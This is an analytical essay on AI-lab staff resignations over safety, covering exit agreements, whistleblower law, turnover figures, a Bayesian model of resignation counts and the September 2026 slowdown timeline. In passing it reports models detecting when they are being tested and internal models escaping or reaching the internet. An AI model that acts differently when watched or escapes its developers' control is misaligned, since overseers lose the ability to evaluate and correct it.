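| A broken promise | OpenAI kept computing power from the Superalignment team (Leike) | Records of computing use, read against the exact promise | Press reports support it; OpenAI has published no figures |
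| Rushed or neglected safety work | Products came before safety processes (Leike); staff took two and a half hours to stop a run (Robinson) | Test dates, alarm logs and internal messages | Considerable support for Leike; Robinson's figure needs the logs |
| An unsafe product | Advertising will lead OpenAI to weaken its rules for ChatGPT (Hitzig) | Repeated tests of the product and a record of rule changes | Open |
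| No company should be building this in present conditions | The race to superintelligence gambles with people's lives (Coxon) | Partly what developers believe and plan; otherwise only the outcome | Colleagues confirmed the beliefs and the missing plan; the danger itself is disputed |

Sharma's letter doesn't fit any of these well. It describes how the work felt to him but gives no example, so nobody can confirm or refute it.

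Claims that a company broke a promise should be the easiest to check, because the company put the promise in writing. But the exact wording matters, as the Superalignment case shows. Someone who read only that OpenAI had promised "20% of its computing power" would have looked for far more than the company had committed to, and might have concluded, for the wrong reason, that it broke its promise.

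Confirming claims about neglected safety work usually requires internal records, but later events can support them. Leike complained in May 2024 that safety processes had come second to products, and The Washington Post's report that July on the hurried tests of GPT-4o supported him. He had also asked for more work on security and monitoring, and both fell short in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Too much had changed by then for the incident to prove that he was right about 2024, but it suggests that he had identified a lasting weakness.

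OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, also described a faster pace, as Robinson had, in a July 2026 memo reported by WIRED. He wrote that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter. As a result, he wrote, "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Chen was explaining why OpenAI needed to reorganise its safety work, and he did not concede that the company was careless. He and Robinson agreed that faster releases had made safety harder to manage, but disagreed, mainly about whether the company was coping.

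Outsiders can test some claims about a product by using it. In October 2025, Adler publicly challenged OpenAI to show that it had dealt with the risks to users' mental health before it introduced erotica to ChatGPT. Ryan Beiermeister and the company's wellbeing advisers shared many of these concerns, and OpenAI eventually shelved the feature. Hitzig's prediction will take longer to judge. Testers could compare ChatGPT's answers with and without advertising, but unbiased answers in the first year would not show that OpenAI could resist the incentive in the fifth.

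Kokotajlo left because he doubted that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and that time may have arrived. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Its pauses that summer are some evidence against his prediction, but it also missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

The view that nobody should be building these systems yet is the hardest to test, but there is evidence on parts of it. Coxon's remark that models know when they are being tested has held up well, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor. Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run is only weak evidence against his description of the company as locked in a race, because forecasters expected the delay to have so little effect. No such evidence can settle Hubinger's estimate. If the chance of extinction within ten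 years were 10%, humanity would still have a 90% chance of surviving, and survival alone would not show whether the risk had been 10% or 1%.

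## What departing staff may say, and what those who stay can do

When William Saunders left OpenAI's Superalignment team in February 2024, he announced it online without explaining why and answered "no comment" when people asked, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. He later compared the company to the Titanic, so his silence that spring did not mean he had no complaint.

People who leave quietly may have no complaints, or they may want a good reference or not want to embarrass friends who still work there. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI might also have signed a contract that forbade them to criticise the company or even mention that the contract existed.

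### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who had seen the contract, said its non-disparagement term lasted for life (quoted in Willison, 2024). Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, meaning the shares they had already earned by working at OpenAI. Piper thought these were likely worth millions of dollars.

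The threat was greatest for people who had been at the company longest, because they had earned the most shares, and they often knew the most too. Nobody could admit to having signed, so outsiders couldn't tell which former employees were satisfied and which had been silenced.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He presumably kept it, because OpenAI withdrew the threat a few weeks after he left.

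Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should never have been in its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on documents giving the company broad power over employees' equity, though he may not have read them closely. It isn't very reassuring that OpenAI never carried out the threat, because it didn't need to while people signed and stayed quiet.

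That same month, OpenAI said it would not cancel vested equity and was releasing former employees from their non-disparagement obligations. The release covered one-directional agreements, which bind the employee but not the company. According to *OpenAI Fallout*, OpenAI had not said that it was contacting everyone, and anyone still bound by the old terms could not have said so publicly.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements, but co-founder Sam McCandlish said it had never tied them to vested equity. He regretted that some had been unclear about whether people could mention having signed, and said everyone was now free to do so. He also promised that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns. Former employees have to trust the company to keep this promise, although suing one of them over a safety warning would now be very embarrassing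 for it.

### What confidentiality still forbids

Companies do not usually publish their exit agreements, so outsiders can't be sure what someone who leaves in 2026 has signed. OpenAI has dropped the policy that tied vested equity to silence, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published even their policies for staff who report wrongdoing, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI company insiders.

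Confidentiality is a separate obligation that usually outlasts the job. Kokotajlo refused the non-disparagement term but remained under a confidentiality agreement. Someone in his position can call the company reckless but can't publish the test results or internal messages that might prove it. This probably helps explain why people who resign publicly tend to state strong opinions but release very few documents.

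OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) counts unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. It also forbids staff from taking documents out of the company's systems unless the law protects them for doing so. Staff may report concerns to government authorities without telling OpenAI first.

Companies can also restrict the research their employees publish. According to Fortune (2024), Miles Brundage wrote that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. An employee may therefore have said nothing publicly about a danger because the company did not approve the paper.

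### Shares and the 2026 listings

OpenAI's promise protects only vested equity. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares that vest over several years, and people who leave early lose any shares that haven't vested. Suppose a researcher receives $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If she resigns after one year, she gives up $1.5 million, even though nobody has threatened her.

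She can lose the same amount if the company dismisses her. Most of OpenAI's staff work "at will", which means the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that the prospect of losing future payouts may discourage employees from speaking up.

People who own vested shares in a private company usually can't sell them freely and may have to wait for a sale the company organises. If the company decides who can take part, it has some power over former employees even after promising not to cancel their shares. A stock market listing removes most of that power, although staff often have to wait some months after the listing before selling.

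Anthropic went public in November 2026. OpenAI was preparing its own offering, reportedly at more than $1 trillion, but by September its timeline had slipped towards 2027, according to Nolan. Some of OpenAI's staff therefore have a financial reason to put off leaving or criticising the company. Anthropic's staff may soon find it easier to do either. If many of them leave in 2027, it may be because they can afford to.

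Even someone who has left may lose money by speaking, since a convincing warning could lower the value of any shares they still own.

### Who the law protects

No general US federal law protects private-sector staff who warn about dangerous AI. Federal protections mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only people who report that a company has broken the law, and a company can often build a dangerous model without doing so. New York is an exception because it protects reports of serious dangers to public health or safety, even if only one person is at risk.

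California's SB 53 partly fills the gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects two groups differently. Any employee can report a violation of the law, which now includes a company's failure to follow its own safety framework or to report a critical safety incident. Only "covered" employees can also report a catastrophic risk when the company has broken no law. These are the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That definition might cover most people whose work involves safety or only a small team, and a court may have to decide which. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

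| Rules | Who can report | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, violations of law | All employees, but not contractors | Anything they reasonably believe breaks the law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
| California, catastrophic risks | "Covered" employees only | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate |
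| Federal bill, not yet law in August 2026 | Employees, and contractors in one version | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Congress, the Justice Department or a manager |
| European Union | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others | Possible breaches of EU law | The company or public authorities, and in limited cases the media |

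Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

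This leaves out large-scale hacking by people using a model, which was Anthropic's main worry about Claude Mythos Preview. An employee might have been protected for reporting a fear that Mythos would attack a power grid on its own, but not for reporting a fear that criminals would use it to do so, unless the company had also broken a law.

Sayidali and colleagues doubt that existing law would clearly have protected an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face incident and warned about it. The damage was far below SB 53's threshold, although an employee might reasonably have expected much worse.

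SB 53 bars employers from using confidentiality agreements, or any other contract or policy, to prevent protected reports, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages, and the law shifts the burden of proof to the employer. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is 0.002% of the law's $500 million annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

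The law may also not cover some AI companies. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have used enough computing power to qualify as frontier developers. Employees of a company that does not qualify can still report lawbreaking under California's general rules, but not a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

#### The federal bill and the European rules

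Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill would let employees who suffered retaliation get their jobs back with double back pay, and would bar contracts that force them to settle such disputes in private arbitration. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections that also covered contractors as an amendment to the annual defence bill that June. AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against bills that include such protections, arguing that trade secrets could leak, according to The Information.

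Sarbanes-Oxley, a US federal law, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Now that Anthropic is listed, its staff may be able to use the law if they believe the company has lied to investors about safety. Another federal law, Dodd-Frank, protects people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. AIWI warns that Dodd-Frank does not protect people from retaliation if they report only inside the company.

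The European rules cover the most people and sometimes protect those who go to the media. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, media disclosures may be protected if the authorities or the company failed to act on a report in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or concealment of evidence. From August 2026, the protection extends to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act, according to Longterm Wiki. But these rules help relatively few of the people closest to the most capable models, because OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work in California.

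### Reporting a concern inside the company

OpenAI's staff can take a safety concern to a manager, the Compliance team or an anonymous reporting line. Compliance consults experts and can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and does not treat this as a formal investigation. It can therefore close a case without judging whether the decision was right. This may work well when a warning hasn't reached the people in charge, but it offers little to an employee who thinks those people are careless.

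AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's and found that it had at least partly addressed 8 of 13 earlier recommendations. But AIWI still found no right of appeal and no clear way for employees to enforce the promise of protection. AIWI's leader, Karl Koch, co-wrote the article with Sayidali and Ganz, so the article and AIWI's assessment are not independent.

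AIWI also cites research in which people who had reported internally made up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. If nearly everyone reports to the company first, they would make up most of the cases even if going to the authorities were equally risky, so the figure doesn't show that reporting internally is more dangerous.

Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI notes that other misconduct falls under separate policies, which Anthropic had not published. The channel's usefulness also depends on how much the Responsible Scaling Policy requires. If an employee thinks Anthropic should pause but the policy leaves that decision to the company's leaders, there may be no breach to report.

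Before OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo about weak security. He said human resources gave him an official warning for it, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. This is only his account, but it suggests why a reporting channel needs to protect people who bypass their managers.

#### Talking to outside evaluators

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

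Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes. OpenAI said, without publishing evidence, that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

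Both sides could be partly right. An employee whose job is to talk to evaluators can still share more than the company has authorised. METR is a private organisation, so it is not among the recipients of protected reports under SB 53, and even a covered employee who told it about a catastrophic risk might have no protection under that law. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communication about their dismissals had discouraged others from speaking freely. Without more details, their former colleagues can only guess what they may safely tell an evaluator.

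### Two letters

In June 2024, 13 people who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Their confidentiality agreements were so broad, they wrote, that they could not speak about their worries. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because these cover illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies for four commitments, in the letter that VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* printed in full:

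- not to forbid or punish criticism about risks
- to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

OpenAI has since largely met the first commitment, and has partly met the second with its anonymous line. It has not accepted the fourth, since its policy still treats leaks to the media as misconduct. A company has good reason to resist that commitment, because an employee might publish something that helps competitors or attackers. Without it, though, employees who have tried every official channel may have no safe way to show the public their evidence.

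The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Nolan (2026), the tools would make it possible to slow development if necessary. The signatories did not ask their own employers to stop.

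The number of signatories is impressive, but signing was probably much less risky than in 2024. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and Altman said the next day that he had discussed the need to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Because many of the staff who signed were agreeing with their bosses, the letter is weak evidence that staff feel free to disagree with their employers, though it is good evidence that worry about the pace of AI extends well beyond the people who resign.

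Individual employees can also speak under their own names, as Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks did at Anthropic in September. Both lead teams, and they confirmed general beliefs about the danger that their chief executive had often expressed himself. A junior employee who publicly described a failed safety test would be taking a much bigger risk.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in an organisation that is getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Voice is usually more effective if the organisation believes the person might leave. But the people who care most about the problem are often the first to go, which leaves fewer people inside to complain.

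Those who favour staying argue that insiders can change decisions before anyone gets hurt. Before his dismissal, Balesni worked with OpenAI's executives and board on a commitment between companies to keep AI models' reasoning understandable, which an outsider would have found much harder to arrange. Insiders can also show colleagues confidential evidence they could not publish. People who trust their employer to listen have a good reason to stay. One Anthropic employee wrote in an online discussion that staff there usually raise safety concerns openly in internal chat channels and that the company takes them seriously.

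Brundage argued for leaving on the grounds that urgent warnings about AI "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry". David Robinson also expected the pressure for major changes to come from outside. But former employees lose access to new evidence, so their knowledge of the company gradually goes out of date.

Hirschman also considered organisations whose actions affect everyone, including those who leave. Researchers who resign from an AI company are still exposed to the dangers of whatever it builds, which is a reason to stay and argue. But Hirschman noticed that this can also become an excuse, because the more dangerous the organisation seems, the more important it seems to have sensible people inside. Someone who reasons this way could stay through almost anything. Employees can partly guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them leave.

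## How much a resignation tells an outsider

If an employee sets such a limit and resigns publicly when the company crosses it, there are good reasons to believe that person. Researchers at AI companies see models and test results that the public does not, and those who resign give up a salary and often shares. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) makes a similar case for insiders in general. Its reporters talked with dozens of people at OpenAI and Anthropic over several months and found them "increasingly spooked and concerned".

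The same article reports the critics' view that these companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that favours them. That suspicion fits executives better than people who have left. Jacob Coxon said of himself in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026): "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He still held shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised that company just as harshly.

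Sceptics reply that every large company loses people all the time, and a few of those who leave will think the company reckless even if it is careful. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 50% is also more likely to resign than a colleague who has seen the same evidence and puts it at 2%, so the public hears mostly from the more worried employees. Those who stay are a biased sample too, since some of them are waiting for shares to vest.

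A lab that hires people who worry about safety will see more safety resignations. Anthropic presumably attracts such people, and they may resign over a compromise that staff elsewhere would hardly notice. A company with no public safety resignations may have an excellent safety culture, or it may have hired nobody who would resign over safety.

I think the sceptics are more often right to doubt what a resignation shows about the company than to doubt the person who resigned. Even if Coxon is sincere and well informed, his resignation can still be weak evidence that Anthropic is more careless than other labs.

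### Staff turnover by company

The leading AI companies do not regularly publish how many safety staff they lose, so the available figures come from outside firms and cover staff in general. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, used LinkedIn profiles to work out how many employees stayed at each company for at least two years. The profiles are self-reported, and the figure for Meta covers the whole company because its AI lab has no separate LinkedIn page.

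Zeki Data, a British data company, compared hires with departures among 20,900 researchers and engineers at 10 companies. The results, published in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), also rely on public information and exclude managers.

| Company | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Nolan) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Nolan) |
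|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 | Not given |

If people leave at a steady rate, OpenAI's two-year retention of 67% means it loses about 18% of its staff a year, and Anthropic's 80% means it loses about 11%. In a group of 300, that would be 54 departures a year at OpenAI and 32 at Anthropic, for all reasons, including exhaustion and better offers. Public resignations over safety are a very small share of these departures.

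Zeki's ratio is harder to interpret because it also depends on hiring, so a fast-growing company will have a high ratio even if people leave at an ordinary rate. A rough calculation can separate the two. OpenAI hires 5.7 people for each one who leaves, a net gain of 4.7. To grow by 97% at that ratio, it would lose about 21 people a year for every 100 it started with. The same calculation for Anthropic gives about 7. These numbers are approximate because the growth rates and the ratios may not cover the same period, but both sources suggest that OpenAI loses people at a considerably higher rate than Anthropic does.

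Neither measure matches the pattern of public warnings. Google DeepMind has the fewest hires per departure of the four companies, but its best-known safety departure is Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and praised the company. The current and former DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan attributed departures to rivals' pay, low morale, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Anthropic, which seems to keep its staff best, lost Coxon and Mrinank Sharma in 2026. Overall turnover is probably better evidence about pay and morale than about safety.

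### Departures in other dangerous work

Nursing homes have much better data on turnover than AI companies do, and the US government now publishes figures for each home. In 2021 the health economists Ashvin Gandhi, Huizi Yu and David Grabowski used payroll records to measure turnover among nursing staff at 15,645 American homes. The median home replaced staff equivalent to 94% of its nursing hours in a year, and turnover was correlated with the homes' official quality ratings. But the study covers all departures, and high turnover can harm patients directly because new staff don't know them, so it doesn't establish that a few public resignations predict an accident.

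The nuclear industry offers a closer parallel. In February 1976, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned together from General Electric's nuclear division and warned publicly that nuclear power was unsafe. Bridenbaugh had worked on problems with the company's Mark I containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material during an accident, and thought it might not withstand the pressure. Reactors with that containment released radioactive material at Fukushima in 2011. The accident did not fully prove him right, because a tsunami had cut off the power there and plants had modified the design since 1976. Still, engineers could investigate his claim for decades without deciding how much they trusted him. Outsiders could learn much less from the number of resignations, since the three men had planned to leave together.

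Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, warned in summer 2018 that exhausted workers and production pressure endangered safety. He asked his superiors to stop the production line, and retired that August. By the following March, two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Investigators mainly blamed the flight-control software, not the factory, so Pierson had noticed a company under pressure but had not identified the fault that caused the crashes. He did not speak publicly until 2019, so anyone counting Boeing's public resignations before the first crash would have missed him.

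### What the number of exits can show

In a hypothetical example, a lab has 300 safety staff. Each has a 0.5% chance of resigning publicly in a given year if the lab's safety culture is sound, and a 1% chance if it is poor. The lab would average 1.5 public resignations a year with a sound culture and 3 with a poor one.

The chance that nobody resigns publicly is 0.995^300, or about 22%, in the sound culture and 0.99^300, or about 5%, in the poor one. At least one public resignation is therefore 78% likely in the sound culture and 95% likely in the poor one, so it is only 1.2 times as likely if the culture is poor (the likelihood ratio). An outsider who considered the two cultures equally likely and then learns of such a resignation should raise the chance of a poor culture from 50% to 55%.

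An outsider can learn more by waiting and counting the exits over the whole year. If exits are rare and independent, the count roughly follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of *m* exits a year, the chance of exactly *k* exits is then *m*^*k* × *e*^(−*m*) / *k*!.

| Public resignations in the year | Chance in a sound culture | Chance in a poor culture | What the count favours |
|---|---|---|---|
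| 0 | 22% | 5% | Sound, 4.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 33% | 15% | Sound, 2.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 22% | Sound, 1.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 13% | 22% | Poor, 1.8 to 1 |
| 4 | 5% | 17% | Poor, 3.6 to 1 |

Exactly one exit in a full year is mild evidence that the culture is sound, because a poor culture would usually have produced more. Four exits are about 3.6 times as likely under a poor culture as under a sound one, which is useful evidence but far from conclusive. Someone who had given the lab a 20% chance of having a poor culture should raise that estimate to about 47% after four exits.

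All of this assumes that staff decide independently, which they often don't. One resignation can make colleagues reconsider staying, and a person who leaves may recruit friends to a new employer. If half of all exits are prompted by an earlier one, and the yearly averages stay at 1.5 and 3, four exits favour the poor culture by only about 1.9 to 1. If an outsider also knows that one resignation set off the other three, the ratio falls to about 0.9 to 1, and the four exits are almost no evidence either way. This doesn't hold if a poor culture makes colleagues more likely to follow each other out.

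The count also needs adjusting for staff size. A sound lab that grows from 300 safety staff to 600 should expect 3 public resignations a year, as many as the poor lab of 300. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has been nearly doubling every year, so its exits could grow as fast without any decline in its culture.

Fear of speaking has the opposite effect. If a poor lab's exit agreements silence two of every three people who would have spoken, its average number of public resignations falls from 3 to 1, and it will usually have fewer than the sound lab. OpenAI's old non-disparagement terms could have had this effect before May 2024.

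Real counts are low and depend on whom one includes. In 2026, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Adding Zoë Hitzig at OpenAI and Sharma at Anthropic brings each company to two. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) says Sharma cited concerns about bioterrorism, but he did not accuse Anthropic of mishandling it. Hitzig and Coxon did not work on safety teams, so they would not count among the example's 300 safety staff. Nobody could tell from these counts which company has the better safety culture.

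Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike, Miles Brundage and Steven Adler all left OpenAI in 2024, probably from a safety staff much smaller than 300. Their departures are stronger evidence than a single resignation, but weaker than if they had decided separately, since they worked at the same company through the same boardroom crisis.

### What gives a resignation more weight

An outsider can learn more by examining one resignation closely than by counting several, and the most valuable thing a leaver can offer is a claim that someone could check. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that staff would take more than two hours to stop a suspicious training run 40% of the time at a lab with a poor culture and 5% of the time at a lab with a sound one. One confirmed delay of that length would favour the poor culture by 8 to 1, more than twice as strongly as four independent resignations.

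The person's role also matters. Someone who ran the tests can describe them from experience, while an equally honest colleague from another team may be repeating a rumour. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports Robinson's complaint that OpenAI's culture left too little room for care between launches. His work on the safety reports gave him direct knowledge of this.

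People who lose something by resigning are less likely to be speaking for personal gain. The loss is easy to overestimate, though, because rival labs compete so hard for experienced researchers that many who resign can find another well-paid job. Leike, for example, joined Anthropic within the month. Even a large loss is evidence only that the person is sincere, and they could still be wrong.

Agreement from current employees weakens the objection that people who resign are unusually worried. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, for example, backed Coxon without resigning. Such support is most informative about things that colleagues could observe themselves.

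| Person | Claim someone could check | Role | Known cost | Named support from inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | His team lacked computing power | Co-led the team | A senior post, though he soon had another | None at the time; OpenAI's chief executive agreed that more work was needed |
| Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | None | Led safeguards research | Not known | None known |
| Hitzig, OpenAI, 2026 | Advertising will weaken OpenAI's rules | Helped shape how the company priced its models | Not known | None known |
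| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | AI developers fear human extinction | Researched how to train models | Anthropic shares two months from vesting | Hubinger, Marks and Joe Benton |
| Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | Staff took two and a half hours to stop a run | Oversaw the safety reports | Not known | None known |

Coxon's resignation ranks highest on cost and agreement, but his claim is more about the industry than about Anthropic's conduct. Robinson's resignation is the most useful for judging one company's safety culture, if someone with access to OpenAI's logs confirms his account of the alarm.

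### The response to Coxon's post

The number of views a resignation post gets doesn't measure its author's credibility. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the day after he published it, according to Axios. Leike's comparable post in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Sharma's letter reached about 1 million in its first 48 hours, as Lichtenberg reports. Coxon's post drew about 19 times as many views as Leike's, although Coxon was a researcher with four months at Anthropic and Leike had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team.

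Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026). In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

Lichtenberg argues that the timing was right. Americans had turned against new data centres that February and March, and by September 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing. When Hinton left Google in 2023, there was no comparable public anger to boost his warning.

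Lichtenberg also suggests a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. A cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so the size of the audience is not evidence that Coxon was right. It could still have changed what companies did.

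### Departures and delays in September 2026

The chief executives called for a slowdown four days after Coxon's post, and OpenAI paused training less than two weeks after that.

| Date | Departures and warnings | Companies' statements and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September | | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warns against scaling at full speed for much longer |
| 8 September | Coxon announces his resignation | |
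| By 11 September | | Sam Altman tells OpenAI's staff that it might coordinate a slowdown with other labs |
| 12 September | | The leaders of four companies endorse a slower pace |
| 25 September | Robinson leaves at around this time | OpenAI announces its second training pause |
| 28 September | | OpenAI says it is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers | OpenAI resumes training |
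| 3 October | Robinson publishes his essay | |

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. New York time on 12 September. An hour later, Elon Musk, whose company had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. Altman also said, in an interview released that day, that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

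#### Did the resignations push the companies?

Political pressure probably had some effect on what the executives said. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress wanted the House to stay in session and act on AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Coxon's post had added a lot to that pressure.

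But Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, also cautions that Amodei's essay "isn't necessarily a direct response" to the resignation. The two things Amodei says convinced him are AI's growing ability to build its successors and the Hugging Face incident. A chief executive might not want to credit a former employee, but Pachocki had published his warning two days before Coxon's post. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

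There is less evidence that the resignations caused the delays. OpenAI's second pause followed a new incident in which a model reached the internet. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor in tests. Robinson's essay appeared after both decisions, so public reaction to it cannot have caused either. An OpenAI spokesperson said Robinson had left the week before the essay appeared, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. His managers may have known about his objections earlier, but nothing public connects those objections to the pause.

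#### Did the same incidents cause both?

This explanation fits the longer record best. In June, Anthropic was already asking for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covers the July break-ins and the staff letter on pacing, which came next. On 18 August, three weeks before Coxon's post, OpenAI attributed its slower development to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking abilities. Coxon and Robinson also both pointed to the year's incidents.

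Comparing February with August helps separate the effect of resignations from that of incidents. In February, Sharma and Hitzig resigned publicly within days of each other, and there was no known incident on the scale of the Hugging Face one. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have paused training in response to the resignations, and that same month Anthropic gave up its general commitment to pause. In August, the companies had serious incidents but no prominent public resignation, and OpenAI slowed down. This suggests that incidents matter more than resignations, though the comparison covers only two months and the companies' models had become more capable by August.

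A resignation could still affect how a company responds to the next incident. In early July, OpenAI repaired a fault and let its tests resume. In September, it halted training over a much less serious problem. The rules it adopted in August may explain the difference, or executives may have been more cautious because Congress was watching. If OpenAI keeps pausing over small incidents after public attention fades, the rules probably explain more of the change.

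#### Was the order chance?

Safety announcements were so frequent that almost any resignation would have come shortly before one. OpenAI and Anthropic announced five pauses, restrictions or delays, on 7 August, 18 August, about 2 September, 25 September and 28 September. On nearly nine days in ten between the first and last of these, the next announcement was 17 days away or less. OpenAI's second pause came 17 days after Coxon's post, so this timing is hardly any evidence that the post caused the pause.

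Chance is a less convincing explanation for 12 September. Four rival leaders agreed in public within nine hours, and three of them were replying to Amodei, so the timing was not a coincidence. It is much harder to know whether Amodei would have published that week without Coxon's post.

### Fewer people to insist on the next delay

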